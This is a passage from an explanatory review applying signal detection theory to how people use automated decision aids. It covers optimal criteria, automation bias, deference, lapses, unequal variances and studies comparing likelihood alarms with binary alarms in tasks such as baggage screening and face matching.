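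A harder task lowers the person's d', so the optimal shift in criterion is larger. With the 90% aid, the best criteria are ±1.10 for a screener with a d' of 2, but ±2.20 for one with a d' of 1. If both use ±0.55, the first makes 176 errors in 2,000 bags instead of the optimal 140. The second makes about 370 instead of about 200, and would do much better by copying the software. People are therefore likely to lose most of an aid's benefit on hard tasks, where they need it most, such as when images are poor.

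### Too much weight on poor aids

People also made the opposite mistake in two older experiments, one published by Meyer in 2001 and the other by Maltz and Meyer the same year. They kept responding to worthless warnings, though they generally gave useful ones less weight than they deserved. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from their review that people give too little weight to valid aids and too much to invalid ones.

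Both mistakes fit sluggish beta, a tendency to adjust the criterion too little when the probabilities or payoffs change. Meyer and Kuchar list examples from unaided work, including quality inspection, military target detection and the reading of dental X-rays. An aid's output changes the probability of a signal from one case to the next, so its user needs to make the same kind of adjustment. If people adjust too little to differences between aids, they will treat good and bad aids too similarly. For example, a screener with a d' of 2 who always uses criteria of ±0.55 gives the right weight to an aid that is right 75% of the time, too much to any worse aid and too little to any better one.

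Carragher and Hancock's results do not necessarily contradict this, because too much weight on a poor aid is hard to detect from overall sensitivity. Their 54.8% system did not significantly impair performance, and they suggest that participants could tell roughly how accurate it was. But if participants had shifted their criteria by ±0.36 with this poor system too, their d' would have fallen only from 1.51 to 1.48. The observed fall was 0.08, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.10. An analyst needs the criteria after each output to find out whether people ignored the system or followed it too much.

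Response times can show that people attend to a useless aid even when their accuracy does not. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students decide whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students did this without an aid, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. They answered more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, which suggests that they considered its advice even though it was no better than chance.

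Sluggish beta describes the shortfall without explaining it. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that people often underestimate an imperfect aid's accuracy, perhaps because they expect machines to be perfect and remember their errors. They also describe how people tend to trust their own abilities too much. But not knowing the aid's accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew the exact figure, and telling people the accuracy made no significant difference to Carragher and Hancock's results.

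### Over-reliance or under-reliance

Studies that compare people's performance with an optimum usually find under-reliance on aids. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid uncritically, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Skitka's participants missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce, while people without an aid missed 3%. Researchers in this field interpret such errors as over-reliance.

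Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measure different things. Experiments on automation bias count errors on cases that the aid got wrong, and compare them with unaided performance or with no errors at all. Experiments on the efficiency of aided decisions measure performance over all cases, or the distance between the criteria, and compare it with the best a person could achieve. When the aid fails to report weapons, the screener who shifts half as far as is optimal misses twice as many of them as without the aid, which looks like over-reliance. However, an ideal user would miss far more (54 against 33). The same screener also rejects some correct advice that an ideal user would accept, but a count of errors on the aid's failures leaves those cases out.

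A simple rule shows when frequent errors on an aid's failures are compatible with good use. Suppose that signals and noise are equally common, both errors are equally serious and the aid is right on a share R of each. After silence, the ideal criterion is ln[R / (1 − R)] / d', and the person misses more than half of the unreported signals if this exceeds d'/2. An ideal user therefore gets most of the aid's failures wrong whenever

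d' < √(2 × ln[R / (1 − R)])

The threshold is a d' of 2.10 for a 90% aid and 3.03 for a 99% aid. Few people reach a d' of 3.03 in a difficult task.

Excluding participants who often follow bad advice can remove good users of an aid from the data. Zhang and colleagues excluded four participants who got more than half of the difficult shapes wrong when an aid that was 82% accurate gave bad advice, taking this as a sign that they were not engaged. But an ideal user of that aid would also get more than half of them wrong if their d' for those shapes was below about 1.74. The excluded participants may therefore have included good users of the aid as well as lazy ones.

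The way researchers split their data can also make people appear to over-rely on an aid. Kunar found that people searching mammograms had the highest d' when the aid's box was correct, a lower d' when there was no box and the lowest when the box was wrong. Misplaced boxes may have drawn attention away from the cancers, but splitting cases by whether the aid was correct can produce the same pattern even when only the criterion moves.

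Nevertheless, some people do rely on aids too much. If Skitka's unaided participants raised false alarms as rarely as they missed events, and their criterion suited the task, their d' was about 3.8. An ideal user with that d' and an aid that announces 94% of events would miss only about 13% of the unannounced ones. If the unaided participants instead raised false alarms in a fifth of uneventful moments, the ideal user would still miss only about 20%. Skitka's aided participants missed 41%, which is more than a well-placed criterion can explain.

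Differences between the tasks may explain this. Participants who judged dots or faces had the evidence in front of them until they answered. Skitka's participants had to check their gauges while keeping a target centred, so they could save effort by leaving the gauges to the aid. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment by Ingleby in which people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. They usually gave the cue too little weight. But when the cue was highly valid, they seemed to listen less carefully and depend on it more, even though the sound alone was still the better guide. People may therefore usually rely too little on an aid when the evidence is easy to see, but be more prone to rely on it too much when checking takes effort. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment described here both varied the effort of checking and measured performance against the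 optimum across a range of aids.

### Students, feedback and frequent signals

Most of this evidence comes from people with no professional experience of the task. Bartlett and McCarley's participants came from a university and were 21 or 22 years old on average. Carragher and Hancock recruited a broader group online and found a similar shortfall, so it is not limited to students. Professionals may not be better at the underlying task. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which passport officers matched faces no better on average than untrained people, although individual officers scored from 57% to 95%. But officers may still set their criteria differently, because an officer who has worked with a system for years has seen far more of its decisions than a participant who sees 84.

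Bartlett and McCarley's participants also received feedback after every image, whereas baggage screeners rarely learn that they missed a weapon. Regular feedback should help people learn how good an aid is, so without it they could set worse criteria. They could also trust the aid more, because they would notice fewer of its errors. Carragher and Hancock report no feedback after individual answers, and their participants still fell well short of the optimum. But their task and aids also differed from Bartlett and McCarley's, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

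Signals were also far more common in these experiments than in most real work. In the dot and face experiments, half of the cases were signals, so most alarms from an accurate aid were correct. If only 1% of bags held a weapon, about 8% of the frames drawn by the 90% aid would be correct. The best distance between the two criteria in ln(beta) would stay the same, but a screener who saw about 11 false frames for every correct one might well start to disregard them. Efficiency was still similar in the baggage experiments, which varied how common targets were. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* tested people with a real system's decisions when mismatched faces were rare. The system helped them but could also bias them, so neither effect requires frequent signals.

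In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, professional screeners had a lower d' when told to use a more liberal criterion, but d_a, which allows for unequal variances, did not change significantly. An analyst who applies the equal-variance benchmark to baggage screening may therefore misjudge how far people fall short of the optimum.

Some aids in professional use are more accurate than any in these experiments. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency requires automated passport gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. If a gate's error rates were exactly at those limits, an officer with the average participant's d' of 1.67 should keep the two criteria 5.9 standard deviations apart. If the officer's best unaided criterion was neutral, an ideal officer would catch fewer than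 one in 1,000 of the impostors the gate accepted. Real officers would probably shift their criteria much less, so they would catch more of those impostors but also stop many more genuine travellers.

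## Deciding whether discrimination was lost or the criterion moved

To find out why people make more errors with an aid, an analyst calculates d' and c separately for each output of the aid and compares them with the unaided baseline. If d' is unchanged and c has moved, the person tells signals from noise as well as before but needs more or less evidence to report a signal. If d' is lower, the person may have lost discrimination, but the analyst first has to rule out several other causes of a lower d'.

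The rule applies to the d' for telling states of the world apart, not to the d' for telling good advice from bad, which Berger and colleagues calculated. It also requires the analyst to split the cases by the aid's output, whereas Kunar split them by whether the aid was right.

A fall in d' only after silence suggests that the person looks less carefully at cases the aid has cleared, while a fall after both alerts and silence suggests something that affects every case, such as a second task that competes for attention.

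A d' that appears unchanged also needs a margin of error. With 100 unreported weapons, the difference between d' after silence and the baseline has a margin of about ±0.3, so an estimate of 2.0 is compatible with a true value of 1.7. At a criterion of 0.55, a drop from 2.0 to 1.7 would raise omissions from 33% to 38%. The analyst should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check whether the interval excludes a loss of that size.

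### Dividing an excess of omissions

Discrimination (d') and the criterion (c) often both change. Suppose the screener with an unaided d' of 2 and c of 0 has a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0.6 when the aid gives no alert. The miss rate is Φ(c − d'/2), so it rises from 16% to 44%. To divide the increase of 28 percentage points between the two causes, the analyst calculates what the miss rate would have been if only d' or only c had changed.

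| d' | c | Weapons missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 34.5% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 22.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 44.0% |

If the analyst changes the criterion first, the criterion accounts for 19 points of the rise in the miss rate and the loss of sensitivity for the other 9 or 10. If the analyst changes sensitivity first, sensitivity accounts for 7 points and the criterion for 21. The order matters because the cumulative normal curve is steepest in the middle. A given change adds more misses when the miss rate is already close to 50%, so each change accounts for more of the rise when it is made second.

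Neither order is more correct, because both changes are present in every decision. The usual solution is to average the two results, which attributes about 20 points to the criterion and 8 to sensitivity. Economists call this average the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. The two causes add up on the z scale, because z(miss rate) = c − d'/2. This quantity rises by 0.85, from −1 to −0.15. The criterion contributes 0.6 of that, and the 0.5 fall in d' contributes half its size, or 0.25. The criterion's share is therefore 71%, or about 20 of the 28 points.

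The division is only approximate. With 100 unreported weapons, 900 cleared harmless bags and a baseline of 1,000 weapons and 1,000 harmless bags, the 95% interval for the fall in d' runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. The 8 points assigned to sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 13.

The result also depends on how the analyst measures the criterion. After silence, this screener's ln(beta) is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. With an intact d' of 2, the same ln(beta) would correspond to a c of only 0.45. If the analyst repeats the calculation with ln(beta) in place of c, the averaged division is 17 points for the criterion and 11 for sensitivity. Sensitivity's share is larger than it was with c because the same trust in the aid, as measured by ln(beta), moves the cutoff further when sensitivity is lower. An analyst should use ln(beta) to measure how much weight the person gives the aid, and c to measure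 where the cutoff lies.

The percentage points assigned to the criterion do not necessarily reflect a fault in the screener's judgment. An ideal user with a d' of 1.5 and the 90% aid would set c at about 1.5 when the aid gave no alert, and would miss 76% of the weapons the aid failed to report. This screener's criterion moved less than half that far.

For commission errors, the analyst uses the person's false-alarm rate after the aid gives an alarm, for which z(F) = −d'/2 − c. A screener with a d' of 1.5 and a c of −0.6 after the aid frames a bag would stop 44% of the wrongly framed bags. The analyst would divide these errors between lost discrimination and a moved criterion in the same way.

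### Deference looks like lost sensitivity

If a screener defers to the aid on a share q of the unframed bags, they catch weapons and raise false alarms only on the rest:

hit rate after silence = (1 − q) × Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate after silence = (1 − q) × Φ(−d'/2 − c)

The table shows what an analyst would calculate for a screener whose d' is 2 and c is 0 whenever they do judge the bag.

| Unframed bags on which the screener defers | Weapons missed | Apparent d' | Apparent c |
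|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 24% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 37% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 58% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 79% | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Deference therefore looks like both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed. The 50% row shows the coin-flip rule, which most closely matched the performance of the simulated baggage screeners in *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*. If those screeners deferred half the time, a low d' on trials where the aid stayed silent would not measure how well they could see the bags.

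The screener in the worked division could also be deferring to the aid. A screener whose d' is still 2, with a c of 0.14, and who defers on 30% of unframed bags would miss 44% of the weapons and stop 9% of the harmless bags. A screener with a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0.6 would produce the same rates. If the screener is deferring in this way, deference explains about 25 points of the 28-point rise in the miss rate, the criterion explains 3, and lost sensitivity explains none. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate cannot distinguish the two explanations, however many bags the screener judges.

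Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy in which people tend to agree with the aid makes their criterion appear to depend on the aid's output. Deference and shifted criteria explained their data about equally well, and they suggested varying signal strength to tell the two apart. A person who weighs the evidence will overrule the aid when the signal is strong enough, whereas someone who defers is as likely to accept the aid's answer when the signal is obvious as when it is faint.

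The next table applies this test to the two possible screeners. Strength is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for the weapon and the average for harmless bags when a person screens unaided. The calculation assumes that the screener who lost sensitivity lost a quarter of it at every strength.

| Strength of the weapon | Caught after silence with lost sensitivity | Caught after silence with 30% deference |
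|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 95% | 69% |

The accounts are easy to tell apart when the weapons are obvious, because the deferring screener can never catch more than 70% of them, but almost impossible to tell apart when the weapons are hard to see. Carragher and Hancock's experiment came close to testing the obvious case by including obvious system mistakes. Participants often left those mistakes uncorrected, which fits some deference better than a modest shift in criterion.

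Confidence ratings can reveal the same ceiling. Each level of confidence acts as a cutoff with its own hit and false-alarm rates, and plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Lower sensitivity brings the whole curve closer to chance. If a deferring screener reports complete confidence in the aid's "no", the curve instead levels off at a 70% hit rate and rises again only at the last cutoff. This check fails if the screener defers but reports doubt.

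Tikhomirov and colleagues compared the accounts directly in two experiments. People saw numerical readings and decided whether each came from a signal or from noise. The task was easier for some participants because their average readings for signal and noise were further apart. Tikhomirov and colleagues fitted the contingent criterion model, a deference model and a mixture model, in which people chose at random between the two strategies in each case.

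The mixture model fitted best. The screener with a c of 0.14 and 30% deference is therefore a realistic possibility, since that screener combines a small criterion shift with deference in the same way. An analyst who fits only the contingent criterion model, with one d' for aided and unaided cases, will attribute the effects of deference to the criterion. If the model allows a separate d' after each output, some of those effects will look like lost discrimination. The experiments do not show how often people would defer in a task like baggage screening, where they have to search for the evidence instead of reading a number.

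### Lapses of attention

A lapse is a case on which the person fails to take in the evidence, perhaps because they are tired or looking elsewhere. If a screener lapses on 10% of bags and passes all of them, d' appears to fall from 2 to 1.8 and c to rise from 0 to 0.2, the same as with 10% deference. If the screener guesses at random on those bags instead, d' falls to about 1.7 and c stays at 0.

Researchers who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, separate lapses from sensitivity by using several signal strengths and plotting the probability of answering "signal" against strength. The curve's position reflects the criterion and its steepness reflects sensitivity. Guesses raise the curve's minimum, and lapses lower its maximum because the person sometimes misses even the strongest signals.

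This method has changed how some researchers explain the decline in performance over a long session. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* reanalyses data from 553 people and attributes the decline to changes in the criterion and lapse rate. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, which analyses judgements of pairs of small visual probes at varying distances apart, reports changes in bias, lapses and guesses but not in sensitivity. Both studies concern time on task, not decision aids, but people usually work with aids in long, repetitive sessions. An analyst who compares an early unaided block with a later aided one could therefore mistake tiredness for an effect of the aid.

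Lapses and deference both lower the ceiling on hits when the aid is silent, so the analyst also has to compare other conditions. A person who lapses will miss some obvious signals even without the aid. After an alarm, a person who defers will flag some obviously harmless bags, while a person who lapses and passes bags by default will miss some obvious weapons. These patterns become the same if the person adopts the aid's answer whenever their attention lapses. The distinction then depends on why the person failed to look, which the analyst cannot tell from the answers alone.

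### Reduced checking of the raw data

An aid can also cause a real loss of discrimination by leading people to examine the evidence less thoroughly. If a screener looks more briefly at every unframed bag, d' falls across all of them. If the screener instead skips some of them and examines the rest as usual, the answers look like deference to the aid.

Ingleby's listening experiments, published in 1974, gave an early sign of this effect. According to Meyer and Kuchar, the three experiments varied how easy the sound was to hear, how readily the visual cue appeared and how valid the cue was, and only a highly valid cue seemed to draw attention away from the sound.

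This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Ingleby's participants may have listened less closely, or listened normally and then deferred to the cue on some trials. An analyst could tell these apart by including a few very loud sounds without a cue. People who were listening less closely would still report them, while people who were deferring would miss some.

Making a task harder does not always make people rely more on the aid. Meyer and Kuchar describe two experiments by Botzer, Meyer and Parmet in which people sorted items by patterns of light and dark areas. Lower contrast made the task more effortful but did not change how strongly people responded to the cues. However, the participants always had the item in front of them. People may be more tempted to skip checking when looking at the evidence takes a separate step, such as opening another file or turning to another instrument.

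People can check less and still make decisions that are just as good. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives advice from an AI and then chooses how much more information to gather, at a cost. They prove that with only two possible states, such as weapon or no weapon, the advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, even if it leads the person to gather less information.

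With three states, advice can do harm by making people confident enough to stop checking too early. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill or unsuitable for the treatment. Their proof for two states assumes that the person interprets the advice correctly and makes the best trade-off between accuracy and effort, so it does not cover someone who stops checking because they overestimate the aid. The proof also concerns the average over all cases, so omissions can still increase in cases where the aid fails.

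Records of what people looked at are the most direct evidence of reduced checking. These can be computer logs of which images, files or instruments the person opened before answering. For a single image, eye tracking can show how often the person looked at the signal. If a screener looks at fewer of the unframed weapons than in the baseline, the search has become less thorough. If they look at just as many but let more of them through, the change came after the search, in recognising the weapon or deciding what to do.

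*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* shows how this can help. Professional screeners worked normally in two blocks of images, and in two others were told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among those who changed their answers, the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. However, the share of prohibited items they looked at barely changed, going from 71% to 74% for familiar items and from 74% to 73% for new ones. Judging by their eye movements, the instruction changed their decisions but not their search.

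Response times would have been misleading here, because the screeners' average time for correctly passing a harmless bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds, which could be mistaken for a more thorough search. Faster responses when the aid is silent are also ambiguous. The person may have stopped looking, or may only need less evidence to agree with the aid. Answers given too quickly for anyone to have inspected the image are better evidence of skipped checks.

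An eye-tracking experiment also needs enough aid failures. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. They set the software's boxes to a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, which would leave 24 abnormal images without a correct alert. That is enough for a pilot study of how boxes affect visual search, but too few to estimate each radiologist's d' precisely when the aid gives no alert.

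### Cases that are hard for both person and aid

Low d' when the aid fails may be unrelated to how people use the aid, because the weapons that software misses are often hard for a screener to see too.

Suppose the screener's evidence and the software's evidence have a correlation of 0.5 within each state. A screener with an overall d' of 2 and c of 0 who ignores the software will miss 44% of the unreported weapons and stop about 13% of the harmless bags that the software cleared. The 13% is lower than the usual 16% because those bags are easier than average. From these rates, the analyst would calculate a d' of 1.3 and a c of 0.5 after silence. After a frame, d' would again be 1.3, but c would be −0.5.

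The screener would have given the same answers with the software switched off, so an analyst who compared these values with the overall baseline would wrongly conclude both that the software had made the screener less sensitive and that the screener was partly relying on it.

An unaided baseline on the same cases, matched for the output the aid would have given, would also show a d' of 1.3 and criteria of ±0.5, so the comparison would correctly find no change. Different people can judge the cases unaided, or the same people can after a break long enough to forget them.

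This check is still needed when the aid improves. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the share of an AI's information that the person already knows stays roughly constant as the AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. But an upgrade changes which cases the aid gets wrong, so the analyst should run the new version on the baseline cases and split them again.

### Unequal variances

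A shift in criterion alone can also change d' if the evidence varies more among signals than among noise cases. This is probably true in baggage screening, because prohibited items differ greatly in how easy they are to recognise.

Analysts describe the inequality by the slope s of the ROC curve after converting both rates with z. The slope is the standard deviation of the noise evidence divided by that of the signal evidence, so equal variances give a slope of 1. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, confidence ratings from 122 professional screeners gave an average slope of 0.54. The measure d_a allows for the slope:

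d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Take a screener with a slope of 0.6 and the usual unaided rates of 84% hits and 16% false alarms. The table shows what happens if this screener moves only the criterion when using the aid.

| Condition | H | F | c | d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 84% | 16% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| After a frame | 92% | 38% | −0.56 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| After silence | 72% | 4% | +0.56 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

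The d' values make the screener seem to become less sensitive after a frame and more sensitive after silence. An analyst could invent a plausible explanation, such as frames distracting the screener from the rest of the bag. Unequal variance can also hide a real loss of sensitivity. If d' after silence had stayed at 2.0 with a c of 0.56, an analyst following the rule would conclude that only the criterion had shifted, although d_a would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.7.

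The same distortion appeared when professional screeners adopted a more liberal criterion. For prohibited items they knew from training, d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01, while d_a, calculated with a slope of 0.6, went from 2.03 to 2.08. For new items, d' fell from 1.63 to 1.27, while d_a fell only from 1.28 to 1.19, a non-significant change. The slope may differ in other tasks and is likely to be closer to 1 when sensitivity is low, so an analyst should estimate it from ratings where possible instead of assuming 0.6.

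Response times may substitute for confidence ratings if nobody collected them. In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) treated faster answers as more confident ones in 11 visual detection datasets. The average d_a was 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from confidence ratings, and the two estimates correlated across people at 0.88 on average. The ordinary d' averaged 1.85 and was most inflated for people with conservative criteria.

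Estimates of the ratio between the two spreads agreed less well, with an average correlation of only 0.45. Miyoshi and colleagues therefore recommend response times as a practical option rather than a full replacement for ratings. The method is safer for the unaided baseline than for aided decisions, where people may answer quickly because they agree with the aid rather than because their own evidence is strong.

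### Patterns and checks

The matched baseline should usually come first, because without it an analyst cannot tell an effect of the aid from an effect of the cases. Several signal strengths and confidence ratings come next, and an experimenter can include both in the same session. Eye movements and records of which information people opened are most useful when d' is still lower after these checks and the analyst needs to know why. Several causes may be present at once, so finding one pattern in the table does not rule out the others.

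| Pattern | Likely cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| d' matches the baseline and c moves towards the aid's output | Shifted criterion | Enough aid failures for a narrow interval around d'; confidence ratings to check for unequal variances |
| d' is lower, but the person still detects very strong signals | Lost discrimination | The same cases judged unaided; several signal strengths; full ROC curves |
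| d' is lower and c moves towards the aid's output; the person accepts even the aid's obvious mistakes | Deference | Several signal strengths, including obvious signals after silence and obvious noise after alarms; full ROC curves |
| The person misses some obvious signals after both outputs and without the aid | Lapses of attention | Strong signals in every condition; results by time on task; response times |
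| d' is lower after silence, and the person looks at fewer signals or opens less information | Reduced checking | Eye movements; records of information opened; very fast answers |
| d' and c after each output match an unaided baseline split by the aid's hidden output | Cases hard for both person and aid | The same cases judged unaided |
| d' is lower after alarms and higher after silence, while d_a is constant | Unequal variances | Confidence ratings and full ROC curves, or response times if there are no ratings |

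## Alarms that show how likely a signal is

A yes-or-no aid shows the same red frame whether the evidence for a weapon is very strong or barely above the software's threshold. A likelihood alarm uses several levels, such as red, amber, yellow and green, to show roughly how probable a signal is.

### Cutting the evidence at several thresholds

A likelihood alarm uses the same continuous evidence as a binary alarm, but the designer divides the evidence scale at several thresholds, and each interval becomes a level. Each level has a likelihood ratio, the share of signals that fall in it divided by the share of noise cases that do. It also has a predictive value, the probability that a signal is present when the aid shows that level. The likelihood ratio depends only on the aid, but the predictive value also depends on how common signals are.

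The user should hold a separate criterion for each level. The formula for the optimal criterion still applies, with the proportions of signal events and of noise events that produce that level replacing the aid's hit and false-alarm rates.

Suppose the designer of the 90% aid keeps its existing threshold and adds two more, one standard deviation above it and one below. The table shows the four resulting levels and the best criteria for a screener with a d' of 2, when half the bags hold a weapon and both errors are equally bad.

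| Level | Weapons, of 1,000 | Harmless bags, of 1,000 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a weapon | Best c | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 611 | 11 | 54 | 98% | −2.00 | 1 | 9 |
| Amber | 289 | 89 | 3.3 | 77% | −0.59 | 16 | 30 |
| Yellow | 89 | 289 | 0.31 | 23% | +0.59 | 30 | 16 |
| Green | 11 | 611 | 0.018 | 2% | +2.00 | 9 | 1 |

With the binary aid, the best criteria were −1.10 and +1.10. The four-level aid lets the screener trust a red marking more than an ordinary frame, and an amber marking less. If only 1% of bags held a weapon, the likelihood ratios would not change, but the chance of a weapon would fall to 35% for a bag marked red and 3% for one marked amber.

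The mixture equations in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* extend to any number of levels, with one term per level. Here they give a best team sensitivity of 3.17, compared with 2.95 for the binary aid and 3.25 for an aid that shows its exact evidence. Two extra thresholds recover about 70% of the sensitivity lost with the yes-or-no output. The ideal user makes 113 errors in 2,000 bags instead of 140, and misses 40 of the 100 weapons below the middle threshold instead of 54.

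Many designers split only the alerts and treat all silent cases as one level. With red, amber and no frame, the best team sensitivity is 3.06. The ideal user stops 56 harmless bags instead of 70 but still misses about 70 weapons, because most of those weapons are in unframed bags, about which splitting the alerts gives the screener no new information. To reduce misses, the designer has to divide the silent cases too.

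### Better decisions and better use of attention

A likelihood alarm could improve the decision about each alarm, which would raise team sensitivity. It could also help people divide their attention, for example by letting them ignore weak alerts while they are busy. This second benefit might appear only in their performance on whatever else they are doing at the time.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced these alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. People did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers, and had to decide whether the numbers came from a signal or from noise. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using either colour or synthetic speech. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention better between tasks, can give them information that they use in their decisions, and need not add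 to the load on attention.

The evidence that likelihood alarms improved decisions was more direct than the evidence that they improved attention. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that likelihood alarms in that experiment did not affect tracking, but improved decisions about the numbers when tracking was difficult. People under pressure may have looked at the numbers more selectively, or they may have had better information when they had little time to look. The experiment had only four participants.

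Later experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin used a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by doing subtractions while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. They could repair a container or let it pass, and lost the same number of points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault. In Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiment, 43% of the binary system's alarms were correct, and participants responded to about 70% of them. A three-level system split the same alerts into alarms that were correct 88% of the time and warnings that were correct 29% of the time. Participants responded to 99% of these alarms and 31% of the warnings, or 47% of all alerts. They also did better on the ordering task than participants with the binary system, so this experiment supports both benefits.

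*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a 2014 follow-up by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, added a fourth level. Forty-four students each judged 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty, without being able to inspect any of them. All three systems had a d' of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts.

| System | Level | Alerts | Correct | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
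| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the binary system, and fewer still with four. The fall in unnecessary repairs was significant, but the fall in missed faults was not. The response counts imply about 22 unnecessary repairs and 14 missed faults with the binary system, and about 9 unnecessary repairs and 10 missed faults with four levels. The extra thresholds all divided the alerts, so cases without an alert gave participants no new information.

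Ignoring alarms reduced the binary group's errors, although it looks like the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms. These participants had no evidence of their own, and more than half of the alarms were false, so someone who wanted to make as few errors as possible should have ignored every alarm. That would have produced 30 errors, all missed faults, compared with 40 errors for responding to every alarm. The participants made about 36 errors, so they responded too often for the payoffs, but a plant manager who feared missed faults might have wanted them to respond more.

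The lowest expected number of errors was 18 with either three or four levels. Participants did better with four levels because they almost never responded to the weakest warnings, whereas with three levels they responded to nearly a quarter of the yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may have reduced the four levels to two, treating yellow like green and amber much like red. A binary alarm set at the middle threshold would also have allowed as few as 18 expected errors, so part of the apparent benefit of extra levels may come from a better-placed threshold.

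This time, the likelihood alarms did not improve performance on the ordering task. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the group with binary alarms responded to only about 55% of them, compared with 70% in the earlier experiment, so likelihood alarms had less unnecessary work to remove. How much attention likelihood alarms free up therefore seems to depend on how much time people would otherwise have spent on weak alerts.

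Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better*, compared three, four and five levels in a similar multitask experiment with 48 people. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but the results for four and five did not differ significantly. Even an ideal user should see diminishing returns. In the running example, an unlimited number of levels would add only 0.08 to the team sensitivity available with four.

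The benefit can also depend on how common signals are. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008), 40 students flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and responded to engine alarms. When the probability of an engine fault was 10%, the likelihood alarm raised accuracy in responding to alarms from 0.51 to 0.77, on a scale where answering every alarm scores 0.50. When the probability was 90%, participants using either system acknowledged practically every alarm, so the likelihood levels could not improve their decisions and accuracy was 0.50 with both systems.

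### Studies that found no gain

In Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 dot-colour experiments, graded output had no detectable benefit over binary output. The aid raised d' by 0.48 in the first experiment, where it gave a colour and a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and by 0.55 in the second, where it gave only the colour. The 95% interval for the difference between these gains runs from 0.27 in favour of the graded aid to 0.41 in favour of the binary one.

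Using the numbers ideally in the first experiment would have raised d' by 0.31 above the best possible with the colours alone. This increase is just outside the interval, so participants probably did not get the full benefit. But they could have gained half of it without this showing in the comparison, especially since different people took part in each experiment.

In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley tested whether changing the format of the aid's cues would help people combine its judgements with their own. The format made no measurable difference.

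In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010), 115 students searched for abnormal shapes among simulated cells. One group worked without an aid, one had a binary aid that classified each image as abnormal or normal, and three each had a different graded aid, which could also leave an image unclassified. All four aids had a d' of 2. The binary aid was right 84% of the time. The graded aids classified 82%, 64% and 47% of images and were right on 90%, 94% and 96% of those, respectively. The aids improved detection, but the graded ones were not significantly better than the binary one.

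Even an ideal user would have gained little from using a graded aid instead of the binary one in Swanson's experiment. Someone with a d' of 2 could reach a team sensitivity of 2.60 with the binary aid, and 2.71, 2.70 or 2.58 with the three graded ones. The last is slightly worse than the binary aid because it gives no verdict on more than half of the images. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed differences this small.

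Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots who kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. Across two experiments, they found no overall benefit from three levels of alert over two. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, the three-level alert sped up responses when tracking was easy but slowed them when it was hard, so more detail may not always help busy people.

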